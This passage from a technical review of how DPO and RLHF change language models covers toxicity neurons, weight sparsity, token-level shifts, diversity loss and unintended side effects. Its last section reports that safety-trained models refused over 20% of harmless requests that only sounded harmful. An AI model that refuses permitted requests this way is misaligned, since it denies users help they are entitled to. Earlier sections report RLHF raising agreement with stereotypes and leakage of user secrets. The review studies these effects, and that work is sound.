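| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original with the 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's drop reproduced | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Original with all toxicity-reducing neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

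The earlier explanation therefore accounted for about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and much less in the larger models. To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds to the hidden vector along the probe's direction, before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons reduced their contribution to toxicity, and the others increased it. The overall drop is the net result of these opposing changes, which largely cancel.

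The toxic neurons account for little of the fall in toxicity because there are so few of them. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, of which 57,501 reduced their contribution to toxicity. If every neuron had changed by the same amount, the net reduction would roughly equal the change in 16,700 neurons, and the toxic group has only 256. The real changes vary in size, and toxic neurons tend to change more than most, but not by enough to make up for their small number.

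Among the neurons that reduced toxicity, activations fell in those whose value vectors point towards toxicity and rose in those whose value vectors point away from it. Patching all of these neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. This result is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Yang and colleagues selected only neurons that had reduced toxicity and left out those that had increased it.

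A second experiment is more convincing because it used no information from the DPO-trained models. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering them in neurons that point towards toxicity and raising them in neurons that point away from it. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it did with DPO. But the changes also affected ordinary text in Llama, where the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real text fell from 0.225 to 0.196. DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

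The count of helpful and unhelpful neurons depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three toxic directions in GPT-2, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity along some and away from it along others. There is good evidence that DPO's effect is widely distributed, but the exact split between helpful and unhelpful neurons depends partly on the probe.

### Editing out the toxic directions

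DPO leaves the toxic value vectors in place, but a developer could edit them directly. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, do this with a method called ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which they first published under the name DeTox. It requires no gradient training. For each layer from the middle of the network upwards, it takes three steps:

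1. Run pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and subtract one hidden vector from the other in each pair. Remove the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic vector, which mostly represents common words.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to pick the strongest directions in what remains. Uppaal and colleagues used two for GPT-2 and ten for larger models.
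3. Remove those directions from the MLP's value vectors. For one direction u of length 1, this replaces each value vector v with v − (u · v)u.

For example, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and v be (1, 2). Their inner product is 2.2, so the edited vector is (1, 2) − 2.2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24). This is at right angles to u, so the neuron can no longer add anything in the toxic direction, however active it is.

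The table compares ProFS, using 500 pairs, with DPO, using 2,000. Toxicity is a percentage, and lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
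| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS lowered toxicity in every model, though only slightly in OPT. Perplexity rose by 7–10% in the other four. Uppaal and colleagues measured accuracy on seven standard tasks only for the four larger models, where the average changed by less than one percentage point. The results show that ProFS needs less data than DPO, but not that it works better when data is plentiful. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DPO took about 6,000 pairs to converge, three times as many as it had here.

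Removing the common-word direction in the first step was essential. Without that removal, GPT-2's toxicity fell to 9.9%, lower than in the working model, but its perplexity rose to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense. The toxicity score alone would not have revealed this damage, which occurred because the raw difference between toxic and non-toxic sentences included a direction that the network needs for basic grammar.

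The edit also removes a neuron's effect along a direction whether the neuron pushes toward toxicity or away from it. This makes ProFS robust to labelling errors. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on half the pairs, the result hardly changed. The removal is only partial, since ProFS leaves the attention parts and the lower layers alone, and the edited models still produced a lot of toxic text.

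Uppaal and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2, both ProFS and DPO lowered the probability of curse words the most and raised that of common tokens such as "a" and "will" the most. This resembles the squeezing effect but isn't evidence for it, because masking, which multiplies every remaining probability by the same factor, would also give common tokens the largest absolute gains. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the relative odds of the common tokens.

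### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Researchers also debate how many weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, counting DPO as a form of it. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6–15% unchanged.

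The changed weights were scattered through nearly every weight matrix in every layer, rather than forming a separate module for the new behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues think most weights stayed unchanged mainly because the model was trained on text it was already likely to write. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step, made almost no difference, with 68.8% of weights unchanged compared with 69.8% before. DPO on responses unlike the model's own changed over 90% of the weights.

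Much of the sparsity in reinforcement learning's weight updates comes from rounding, so it doesn't establish that training leaves most of the model alone. Developers usually store and run these models in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears when the software rounds the weight to this format. A typical reinforcement learning step changes a weight by about 0.000003. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, so it takes roughly 13 steps in the same direction to change the rounded value.

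Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, so the training signal reached almost the whole network. Yet after rounding, about 99% of weights stayed the same from one step to the next. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) had already repeated their own training in float32, a more precise format. The resulting models performed identically, but their weight updates were no longer sparse.

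Rounding may explain only part of the sparsity. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the changed weights again, using a test designed for bfloat16. RLVR still left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as expected if rounding causes it. But five RLVR runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the starting model influences where larger changes occur, and that rounding hides smaller changes elsewhere.

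Later work supports parts of both accounts. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that RLVR changes fewer stored weights than SFT, and reports that the number grows as training continues. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), a follow-up by Mukherjee and others, found even sparser updates with plain gradient descent than with Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam rescales each weight's step, so even a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far as the others. Without that rescaling, more changes stay below the rounding threshold. Most of these experiments trained models to reason, so they are only indirect evidence about toxicity training.

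### What weights and activations reveal about behaviour

Predictions share most of the network's weights, so even a sparse update could alter every prediction. A high cosine similarity between the weights before and after training doesn't guarantee that outputs stayed the same. In all four of Yang and colleagues' models, the MLP value vectors kept a similarity of about 0.99 after DPO, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 7% in GPT-2 and more than doubled in Llama.

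Shenfeld and colleagues compared several measures of change in a small image network. They trained it to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34–58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure, and changes in activations accounted for 52–55%. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the digit task accounted for 96%, though the equivalent figure in language models was 71%. Measurements of outputs, such as how many next-token predictions change, are therefore a better guide than measurements of weights to whether the effects of training stay confined to their target.

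Internal measurements show better than output tests whether training has removed a behaviour or only suppressed it. A model that never insults anyone on a test set may still be able to do so. Yang and colleagues suspect that the change made by training is fragile because it is spread so thinly across the network that a small disturbance anywhere might bring the behaviour back.

Suppression isn't necessarily a failure, though, because a model that had lost its representation of insults might no longer recognise one in a message it was moderating, or be able to write about William the Bastard. Locality across contexts requires the model to keep that knowledge and use it selectively. Intact toxic value vectors are compatible with this, but they are equally compatible with an update that also changed the model's wording in unrelated text, such as recipes.

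## How many predictions change, and how far the changes carry

Researchers can run the same text through a model before and after training and compare the two next-token distributions at every position. These comparisons suggest that training often leaves most predictions nearly unchanged. In mathematical reasoning, though, the few predictions that do change can alter everything the model writes after them.

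### Ranking the same tokens under two models

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison that covers all the training that turns a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model. The researchers gave Llama-2-chat 1,000 questions and took its most likely token at each step. They then gave the base model, Llama-2, the same preceding text and recorded how it ranked each of the chat model's tokens. They call a position unshifted if the base model also ranked the token first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted if it ranked the token lower.

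On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. For three pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, the shifted share is 5–7% in the paper and 5–8% on the project's web page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023). Most of the shifted tokens set the style of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried information were mostly unshifted. When the question was which dog breed is smallest, for example, both models ranked "Chihuahua" first. The differences were largest near the start of a reply and shrank later.

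A token can keep its rank even when its probability changes a lot. If "Chihuahua" is the top-ranked token in both models, with a probability of 0.4 in the base model and 0.99 in the chat model, the position counts as unshifted, although the combined probability of all the other tokens has fallen from 0.6 to 0.01.

A tuned model can agree with its base model on most tokens and still differ from it in most replies. If the unshifted positions were scattered at random, the chance that the first ten tokens of a reply were all the base model's first choice would be 0.777¹⁰, or about 8%. The real figure is probably lower, because shifts cluster at the start of replies.

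This study provides little evidence about the effect of RLHF alone, because Llama-2-chat had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the chat models in the other two pairs had only supervised fine-tuning.

### Measuring the whole distribution

The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba made a more detailed comparison in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by RLVR to solve mathematics problems. At every position in the trained models' answers to AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, they computed the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the old and new predictions. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

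JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M).

JS divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on which model comes first, and it stays finite when only one model gives a token zero probability. The team treats values above 0.1 as large. If only two words are possible, a change in their probabilities from 72% and 28% to 28% and 72% gives a divergence of about 0.1.

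One model was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets each update raise a token's probability further than usual. Its JS divergence from the original model was near zero at more than 83% of positions. The other was trained with SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe, and its divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions. The pattern held on a second year of AIME problems, on a set of graduate-level science questions and in models from other families.

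Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed many more positions than RLVR did, and they were spread throughout the answer. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the SFT model learned from 42,000 examples distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1, while the RLVR models learned from their own attempts. The result still fits the view, shared by Lambert and by Shenfeld and colleagues, that a model drifts less when it trains on text it already tends to write.

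Sparse changes can still be numerous. If DAPO changed even 10% of predictions noticeably, a solution of 3,000 tokens would contain 300 changed predictions.

JS divergence is also poor at detecting the change that a toxicity update is meant to make. If an unwanted word falls from 1% to 0.1% and the other words keep the same probabilities relative to each other, the divergence is only about 0.002. The position would look almost unchanged even though the suppression had worked. Unintended changes to other rare words could be just as hard to see.

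The team's main measurements are even less sensitive to rare words, because they include only the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability, the same cutoff the models used to generate their answers. A word with a probability of 1% would usually fall outside that cutoff in both models. When the team repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions, most positions still showed almost no change, so the cutoff did not create the overall pattern, though the result is still about tokens the models were likely to write.

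### Which predictions changed

On average, changes were largest at the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach. They shrank through the middle and grew slightly at the end, where the model formats the result and stops. Individual answers varied a lot, with large changes scattered throughout.

The token alone did not determine whether its prediction changed. "The" was one of the most common tokens at the positions with large changes, yet its prediction barely changed at most of its occurrences. This shows that training can change the use of a word after some prefixes and not others, which is encouraging for limiting changes to particular contexts.

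At the positions with large changes, the trained model's top token was usually one the original model had already ranked highly. It was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, the top token stayed the same but its probability changed. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the original model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

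SimpleRL mostly changed predictions the original model was uncertain about, while DAPO also reversed some confident ones. To isolate one cause of this difference, the team trained a seven-billion-parameter model using DAPO with two different limits on upward steps. With the stricter limit, training changed predictions at fewer positions, but the largest changes were larger, and more of the probability ended up on one or two tokens. A developer who tightens the limit to protect the rest of the output may therefore reduce the number of changes without making them milder.

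### Swapping tokens between the models

To find out how far these changes carry, the team had two models write an answer together. One was the main model and the other could intervene. At each step, the software computed both models' predictions from the text so far and applied a switching rule:

- If the JS divergence was at or below a threshold ε, it drew the next token from the main model.
- If the divergence was above ε, it drew the next token from the other model.

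In the forward direction, the original model wrote the answer and the trained model intervened. In the reverse direction, they swapped roles. For the 32-billion-parameter models, ε ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The team also capped the number of interventions, after which the model writing the answer finished it alone.

In many interventions, the second model supplied the token that the main model would have written anyway. In the forward test with SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the trained model intervened about 75 times per answer but changed 38 tokens. The table counts only the tokens that changed.

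| Problems | Trained model | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
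| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Replacing 38 of the original model's tokens with the SimpleRL model's was enough to triple its accuracy on AIME 2024, and putting 29 of the original model's tokens back into the SimpleRL model's output erased the gain. DAPO had improved accuracy much more, and transferring or removing that improvement took several times as many tokens. In every test, around 90% or more of the text still came from the model whose output was being edited.

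The capped runs are the most direct evidence that changing a few tokens affects later predictions. After the last intervention, the original model wrote the rest of the answer, so only the changed text before each prediction could make it differ from the model's usual one. The first few inserted tokens measurably raised accuracy, which kept climbing as the cap on interventions rose. When the original model chose a few early tokens for the trained model, the trained model often failed to recover.

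Most of the inserted tokens were plausible substitutes, and many would seem interchangeable to a human reader, but they still led to different lines of reasoning. Suppressing a word could therefore change the text that follows even when the model replaces it with a close synonym, which seems like the safest possible edit.

### What the swaps leave open

A swap probably has larger consequences in mathematics than it would in conversation, because one wrong step can ruin the answer to a competition problem, while a question about gardening has many good answers. The experiment also measured correct answers, which RLVR had rewarded, so it shows that the swapped tokens carried the intended effect of training but not how far side effects would spread.

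The switching rule also selected the positions where the two models disagreed most. The results show that a few tokens chosen this way can steer a long answer, but a few arbitrary tokens might not. A toxicity update might change tokens that have little effect on the rest of the reply, such as when "damn cold" becomes "very cold".

Matching accuracy is also a weaker result than matching text. *Sparse but Critical* proves a bound for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence instead of JS. The KL divergence between the mixed model's and the intervening model's answers is at most ε times the expected number of tokens that the main model writes without intervention. With ε = 0.03 and 1,000 such tokens, the bound is 30, which would allow the two models to write almost entirely different texts. The true divergence is typically far below the bound, but small differences at these tokens could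 still add up to different wording.

The team counted changed predictions only in answers that the trained model had written, so they would have missed any damage to predictions after prefixes that the model no longer produces.

### The number of plausible continuations

Another way to detect changes in whole outputs is to measure how many ways a model might continue a text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the branching factor, which is *e* raised to the average entropy per token. The entropy of a next-token distribution is −Σ P(x) · ln P(x), so a model that always chose evenly among five tokens would have a branching factor of 5. The earlier prediction after "So long and thanks for", with probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08, has an entropy of 1.21, which gives a branching factor of about 3.4.

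Researchers drew 50 responses per prompt from base models and their aligned versions, mostly from the Llama family, for tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The aligned models' branching factor was typically between a fifth and a half of the base models'. The gap could be much larger at the start of a response, where the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2 in one case.

Removing a rare toxic word can't account for a change of this size. If a prediction offers the equivalent of 12 choices and a developer removes one token with a probability of 1%, leaving the relative odds of the others unchanged, the branching factor falls only to about 11.6. Nearly all of the fall to 1.2 must therefore come from shifts among the remaining tokens. Developers wanted some narrowing, since a base model may answer a question with more questions.

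RLHF caused only part of this narrowing. In one publicly released training pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35. Adding either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization, the standard reinforcement learning method in early RLHF) then lowered it to 2.17, a further drop of about 8%. The relative size of the two drops varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning produced a drop of 42.3% and DPO one of 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO produced the larger drop, 25.6% against 14.9%.

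Text also becomes more predictable as it gets longer, even in base models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped in both base and aligned models, then fell again as the models went on writing. Comparing a short reply with a long one could therefore make an effect of length look like an effect of training.

Another experiment resembles the forward swaps but uses ordinary instructions instead of mathematics. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, and a much smaller aligned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied a word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the response, and the branching factor then fell. Yang and colleagues conclude that a few stylistic words, such as "Sure", can lead a base model to a narrow set of continuations that it had already learned.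 The method itself may cause part of the fall, because the smaller model supplied words where the base model was least certain.

We can't tell from a low branching factor which responses disappeared. Two phrasings of the same idea count as different choices, so the branching factor can fall sharply while the range of meanings stays the same. Its value also depends on how a model divides words into tokens and on the number of samples, so the ratio of a base model's branching factor to that of its aligned version is more reliable than either value alone.

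### Phrases that recur in answer after answer

RLHF also narrows the wording of complete responses. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, generated 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts from base and RLHF models. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's responses. About a quarter of the responses shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

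The researchers then aligned the responses to each prompt using software that biologists use for genetic sequences. The RLHF responses shared "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared word for word at the same point in the alignment in at least a fifth of the responses. For a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the RLHF responses followed the same sequence of fixed phrases, with varying text in between. The base model's responses had no such structure.

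General repetitiveness doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling settings until the two models used a similar variety of short word sequences overall, and the RLHF model still repeated far more long passages across responses. They hypothesize that the fixed phrases work as an outline, helping the model stay coherent over a long answer by making its later text easier for it to predict.

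Anchor spans are strong evidence that RLHF changes the distribution over whole outputs, not just the probability of unwanted words. Before training, the model could begin and develop an answer about Python in many ways. Afterwards, a few outlines have much of the probability, even though the others were no more toxic.

In the same study, the measured change also depended on who wrote the text. On its own responses, the RLHF model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base model's average was well below 0.7. On text written by people, the RLHF model spread its probability across slightly more tokens than the base model did. A test that used only generated responses would have shown a large increase in certainty and missed the slight change in the opposite direction on human text.

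The RLHF models also became worse at predicting other people's text, across nine collections that ranged from web pages and scientific papers to conversations with chatbots. The loss on chatbot conversations is more surprising than the loss on web pages, because RLHF trains a model to write good answers, not to imitate the internet, and the conversations are much closer to what these models learned to write. Even after further training on each collection, the RLHF models predicted it less well than base models given the same training. Alignment therefore affects predictions well beyond the model's own responses, although these comparisons again include supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF.

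### Did the lost diversity matter?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent loss of diversity after alignment is either quality control or a change in how a model presents information. A base model might answer a disputed question with "yes" in one sample, "no" in the next and irrelevant computer code in a third. An aligned model tends to write one long answer that covers both sides, and to give much the same answer every time.

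One study compared Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat on 434 yes-or-no questions about contested topics, taking five answers per question from each. The similarity between answers to the same question, measured by the share of word stems in common, was 0.17 for Llama 2 and 0.36 for Llama 2 Chat. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both.

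Lake and colleagues also tested whether alignment had removed useful content. For each chat-model answer to 50 open-ended questions, they drew five base-model answers, and GPT-4 rated how helpful each one was and how much of its content the chat answer covered. Helpful base-model answers tended to contain little that the chat answer lacked, and those with a lot of missing content tended to be unhelpful. With suitable examples and hints in its prompt, a base model could also produce answers as similar to the chat model's as those were to one another. This suggests that alignment selected from responses the base model could already give.

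Whether this counts as lost diversity depends partly on how researchers measure it. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) grouped ten outputs per prompt by meaning. The base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the aligned version, but the aligned version's outputs scored 5.95 times as high on quality. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) took quality into account when measuring diversity and found that training with human preferences increased diversity. Good outputs duplicated one another more often after this training, but the increase in good outputs outweighed the duplication.

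Later work suggests that filtering out bad answers explains only part of the loss of diversity, and that the loss varies with the task and the training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two model lines, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages of training. On school mathematics problems, the final reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct, as probability gathered on the dominant correct method. Filtering out bad answers doesn't explain why a model would stop using other correct methods. In Think, which had already lost most of its diversity, the same stage increased diversity on most tasks.

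There is also some evidence that preference training narrows a model's responses in a domain it wasn't trained on. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with 0.35 for GRPO, 0.24 for DPO and 0.21 for PPO. A measure of logical differences between the summaries barely changed under GRPO and PPO, so the summaries still made distinct claims.

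Lake and colleagues' argument is a persuasive reply to the worry that alignment hides useful information, but it doesn't show that alignment can change only the targeted words. A model that used to say "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and now always discusses both, has changed its output almost completely. A user might prefer the new answers, and a developer might have intended them. But a developer who only wanted fewer insults would also have got a different style of answer.

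### A swap test for suppressed words

None of these experiments suppresses a chosen word and then tracks how the rest of the text changes. The swapping method could do this with several modifications.

The test would need three models: the original, one trained to avoid a list of insults, and a control trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with a reward unrelated to insults. Researchers should compare the models' predictions on text from all three models and from people, to avoid depending on the trained model's own writing. The text should include quarrels, recipes and history essays that mention William the Bastard.

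At each position, researchers could remove the insults from the original and new distributions, rescale what remains, and compute the JS divergence between them. This would exclude the intended drop, and the result would be zero if the other tokens had kept their relative odds. A positive value wouldn't necessarily indicate a side effect, because the ideal update under RLHF also makes words such as "load" rarer if they tend to lead to an insult. In quarrels, researchers would need to estimate that effect by sampling many continuations from the original model. In recipes, the chance of an insult is so small that the ideal update changes almost nothing, so any difference clearly larger than the control's would be a side effect.

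The swaps would then test how much these differences affect the rest of the response. The original model would write each response, except for a few tokens that the trained model would supply at positions where the rescaled distributions differ. The original model would then finish the response alone. Researchers would record whether the swaps changed the response's topic, opinion or length, or turned it into a refusal, rather than measure its accuracy.

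They would also need a baseline, because redrawing any token can change the rest of a text even if the model is the same. In the baseline runs, the original model would redraw its own token at the same positions. If the trained model's tokens changed the mix of topics and opinions no more than these redraws did, the cascade would be leading to responses that the original model could already give, in roughly the same proportions. If the trained model's tokens consistently pushed responses one way, such as towards refusals or a single stock opening, the suppression would have spread to text unrelated to insults.

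## Effects on behaviour nobody targeted

Several groups have trained or steered a model for one purpose and then tested it on something else. They found side effects in how the models handled dialects, answered harmless questions, and gave advice on subjects that were not in the training data.

### Detoxification and minority groups

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium. One fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments. Two steered the model as it generated text, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a second, smaller language model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic.

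The researchers then measured perplexity on three sets of non-toxic tweets. One set was in African-American English, and a second had the same content in what they call White-Aligned English. The third mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Steering with the classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the identity tweets.

The gap in perplexity between AAE and White-Aligned English grew with the strength of detoxification. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE. When the researchers strengthened the method that uses a second language model, the ratio reached almost 400. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with the original model's. The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts, above all at staying on topic.

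Part of the general damage probably occurred because the detoxification data were online comments and the test data were tweets. But both dialect sets were tweets, so this mismatch doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a different design. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text, after removing documents that Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold kept 22% of the documents.

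With that filter, the loss (the average negative log-probability per token) rose by 7% on the least toxic test documents and 34% on the most toxic ones. The model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. But human ratings of how comprehensible, grammatical and consistent its text was differed by at most 4% from those for the unfiltered model.

Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-Aligned English. Having less training data could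 explain a general rise in loss, but it doesn't explain these differences between groups as easily.

### How a classifier turns identity words into toxic words

Both groups blame the data behind toxicity classifiers. Xu and colleagues describe two sources of error. Annotators who don't know AAE often mistake it for abuse, and the names of minority groups appear unusually often in toxic text because many truly toxic comments attack those groups.

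Suppose 100 comments in a training set contain the word "gay" and 30 of them are toxic, compared with 5% of all other comments. A crude classifier based only on this word would give every comment containing it a toxicity score of 0.30 and every other comment 0.05. A filter with a threshold of 0.2 would then delete all 100 comments, including the 70 harmless ones.

RLHF would train the same error into the model. In Korbak and colleagues' example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Here that probability is 0.70 with the word and 0.95 without it. The ideal update therefore multiplies the odds of a text that mentions the word, relative to one that doesn't, by 0.74 when β = 1 and by 0.05 when β = 0.1.

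Welbl and colleagues saw signs of this error in their models' output. After strong detoxification, Perspective API still scored some text as very likely toxic, but human raters judged most of that text harmless. For the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Training further against the same classifier would therefore have removed a lot of harmless text.

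They also proved that loss can hide this kind of damage. Suppose that software filters a model's output and accepts every text with probability at least ε. Filtering then divides the probability of any text by at most 1/ε, so for a text of n tokens the loss per token rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n.

If the filter accepted 1% of harmless text about women and all other text, a harmless 100-token text about women would become a hundred times rarer relative to other text, but its loss per token would rise by at most 0.046. So a large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, but a small gap is only weak evidence against it.

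These models are small and old, and neither group used RLHF. Researchers have since tested RLHF models for a different bias, willingness to agree with stereotypes, but those tests don't show whether current methods still make models worse at handling dialects.

### Five tests after ordinary RLHF

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four base models (Llama-7B and three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then applied either PPO or DPO. The table gives the average changes from the base models, relative to their original scores.

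| Behaviour | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognise that an action is wrong (983 wrong actions) | 31% better |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text | Almost none |
| Stereotypical bias | Say whether 1,152 stereotyped statements are true | 150% more agreement |
| Truthfulness | Choose the true answer to 817 questions | 25% less accurate |
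| Privacy | Keep a secret that the user has just shared (1,800 prompts) | 12% more leakage |

A greater readiness to say yes could have produced both the improvement on the ethics test and the worse result on the bias test. The right answer in the ethics test was always yes, the action is immoral, and the biased answer in the bias test was also always yes. Li and colleagues suspect that training on helpfulness made the models agree with users more. Adding morally acceptable actions to the ethics test would have helped to separate better judgement from readier agreement.

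The bias score also counts unclear answers as unbiased. Base models often fail to answer directly, so part of the increase from below 0.4 to above 0.8 may reflect models learning to answer at all.

The net change in toxicity was within the margin of error because the two stages of training had opposite effects. Perspective API rated 5.7% of the preferred responses as toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred responses therefore taught the models some toxic language, and PPO or DPO then reduced it by contrasting preferred responses with rejected ones. The imitation stage also caused most of the change in bias and truthfulness, while PPO and DPO caused most of the extra privacy leakage.

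The people who compared these responses judged helpfulness and harmlessness as a whole, so the reward affected many kinds of behaviour at once, unlike a targeted penalty. The study therefore can't show that penalising a list of insults would make a model agree with stereotypes. But it shows that a toxicity score can stay almost the same while other behaviour changes a lot, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed most of what the training did.

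### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal is closer to the case of unwanted words, because the training has a specific target. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* follows three models through a common form of safety training, which mixes 20,000 ordinary instructions with 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test requests. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose together throughout training.

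The explanation rests on K, the factor in the formula for a training step that measures the similarity between contexts. The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful requests and 25 harmless look-alikes and found that it was high between the two groups. It also stayed high during training, so training the model to refuse harmful requests kept making it more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

The effect also extended to prompts that did not resemble harmful ones. The researchers added up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the total reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training. The model would still usually answer, so counting its refusals could miss the change.

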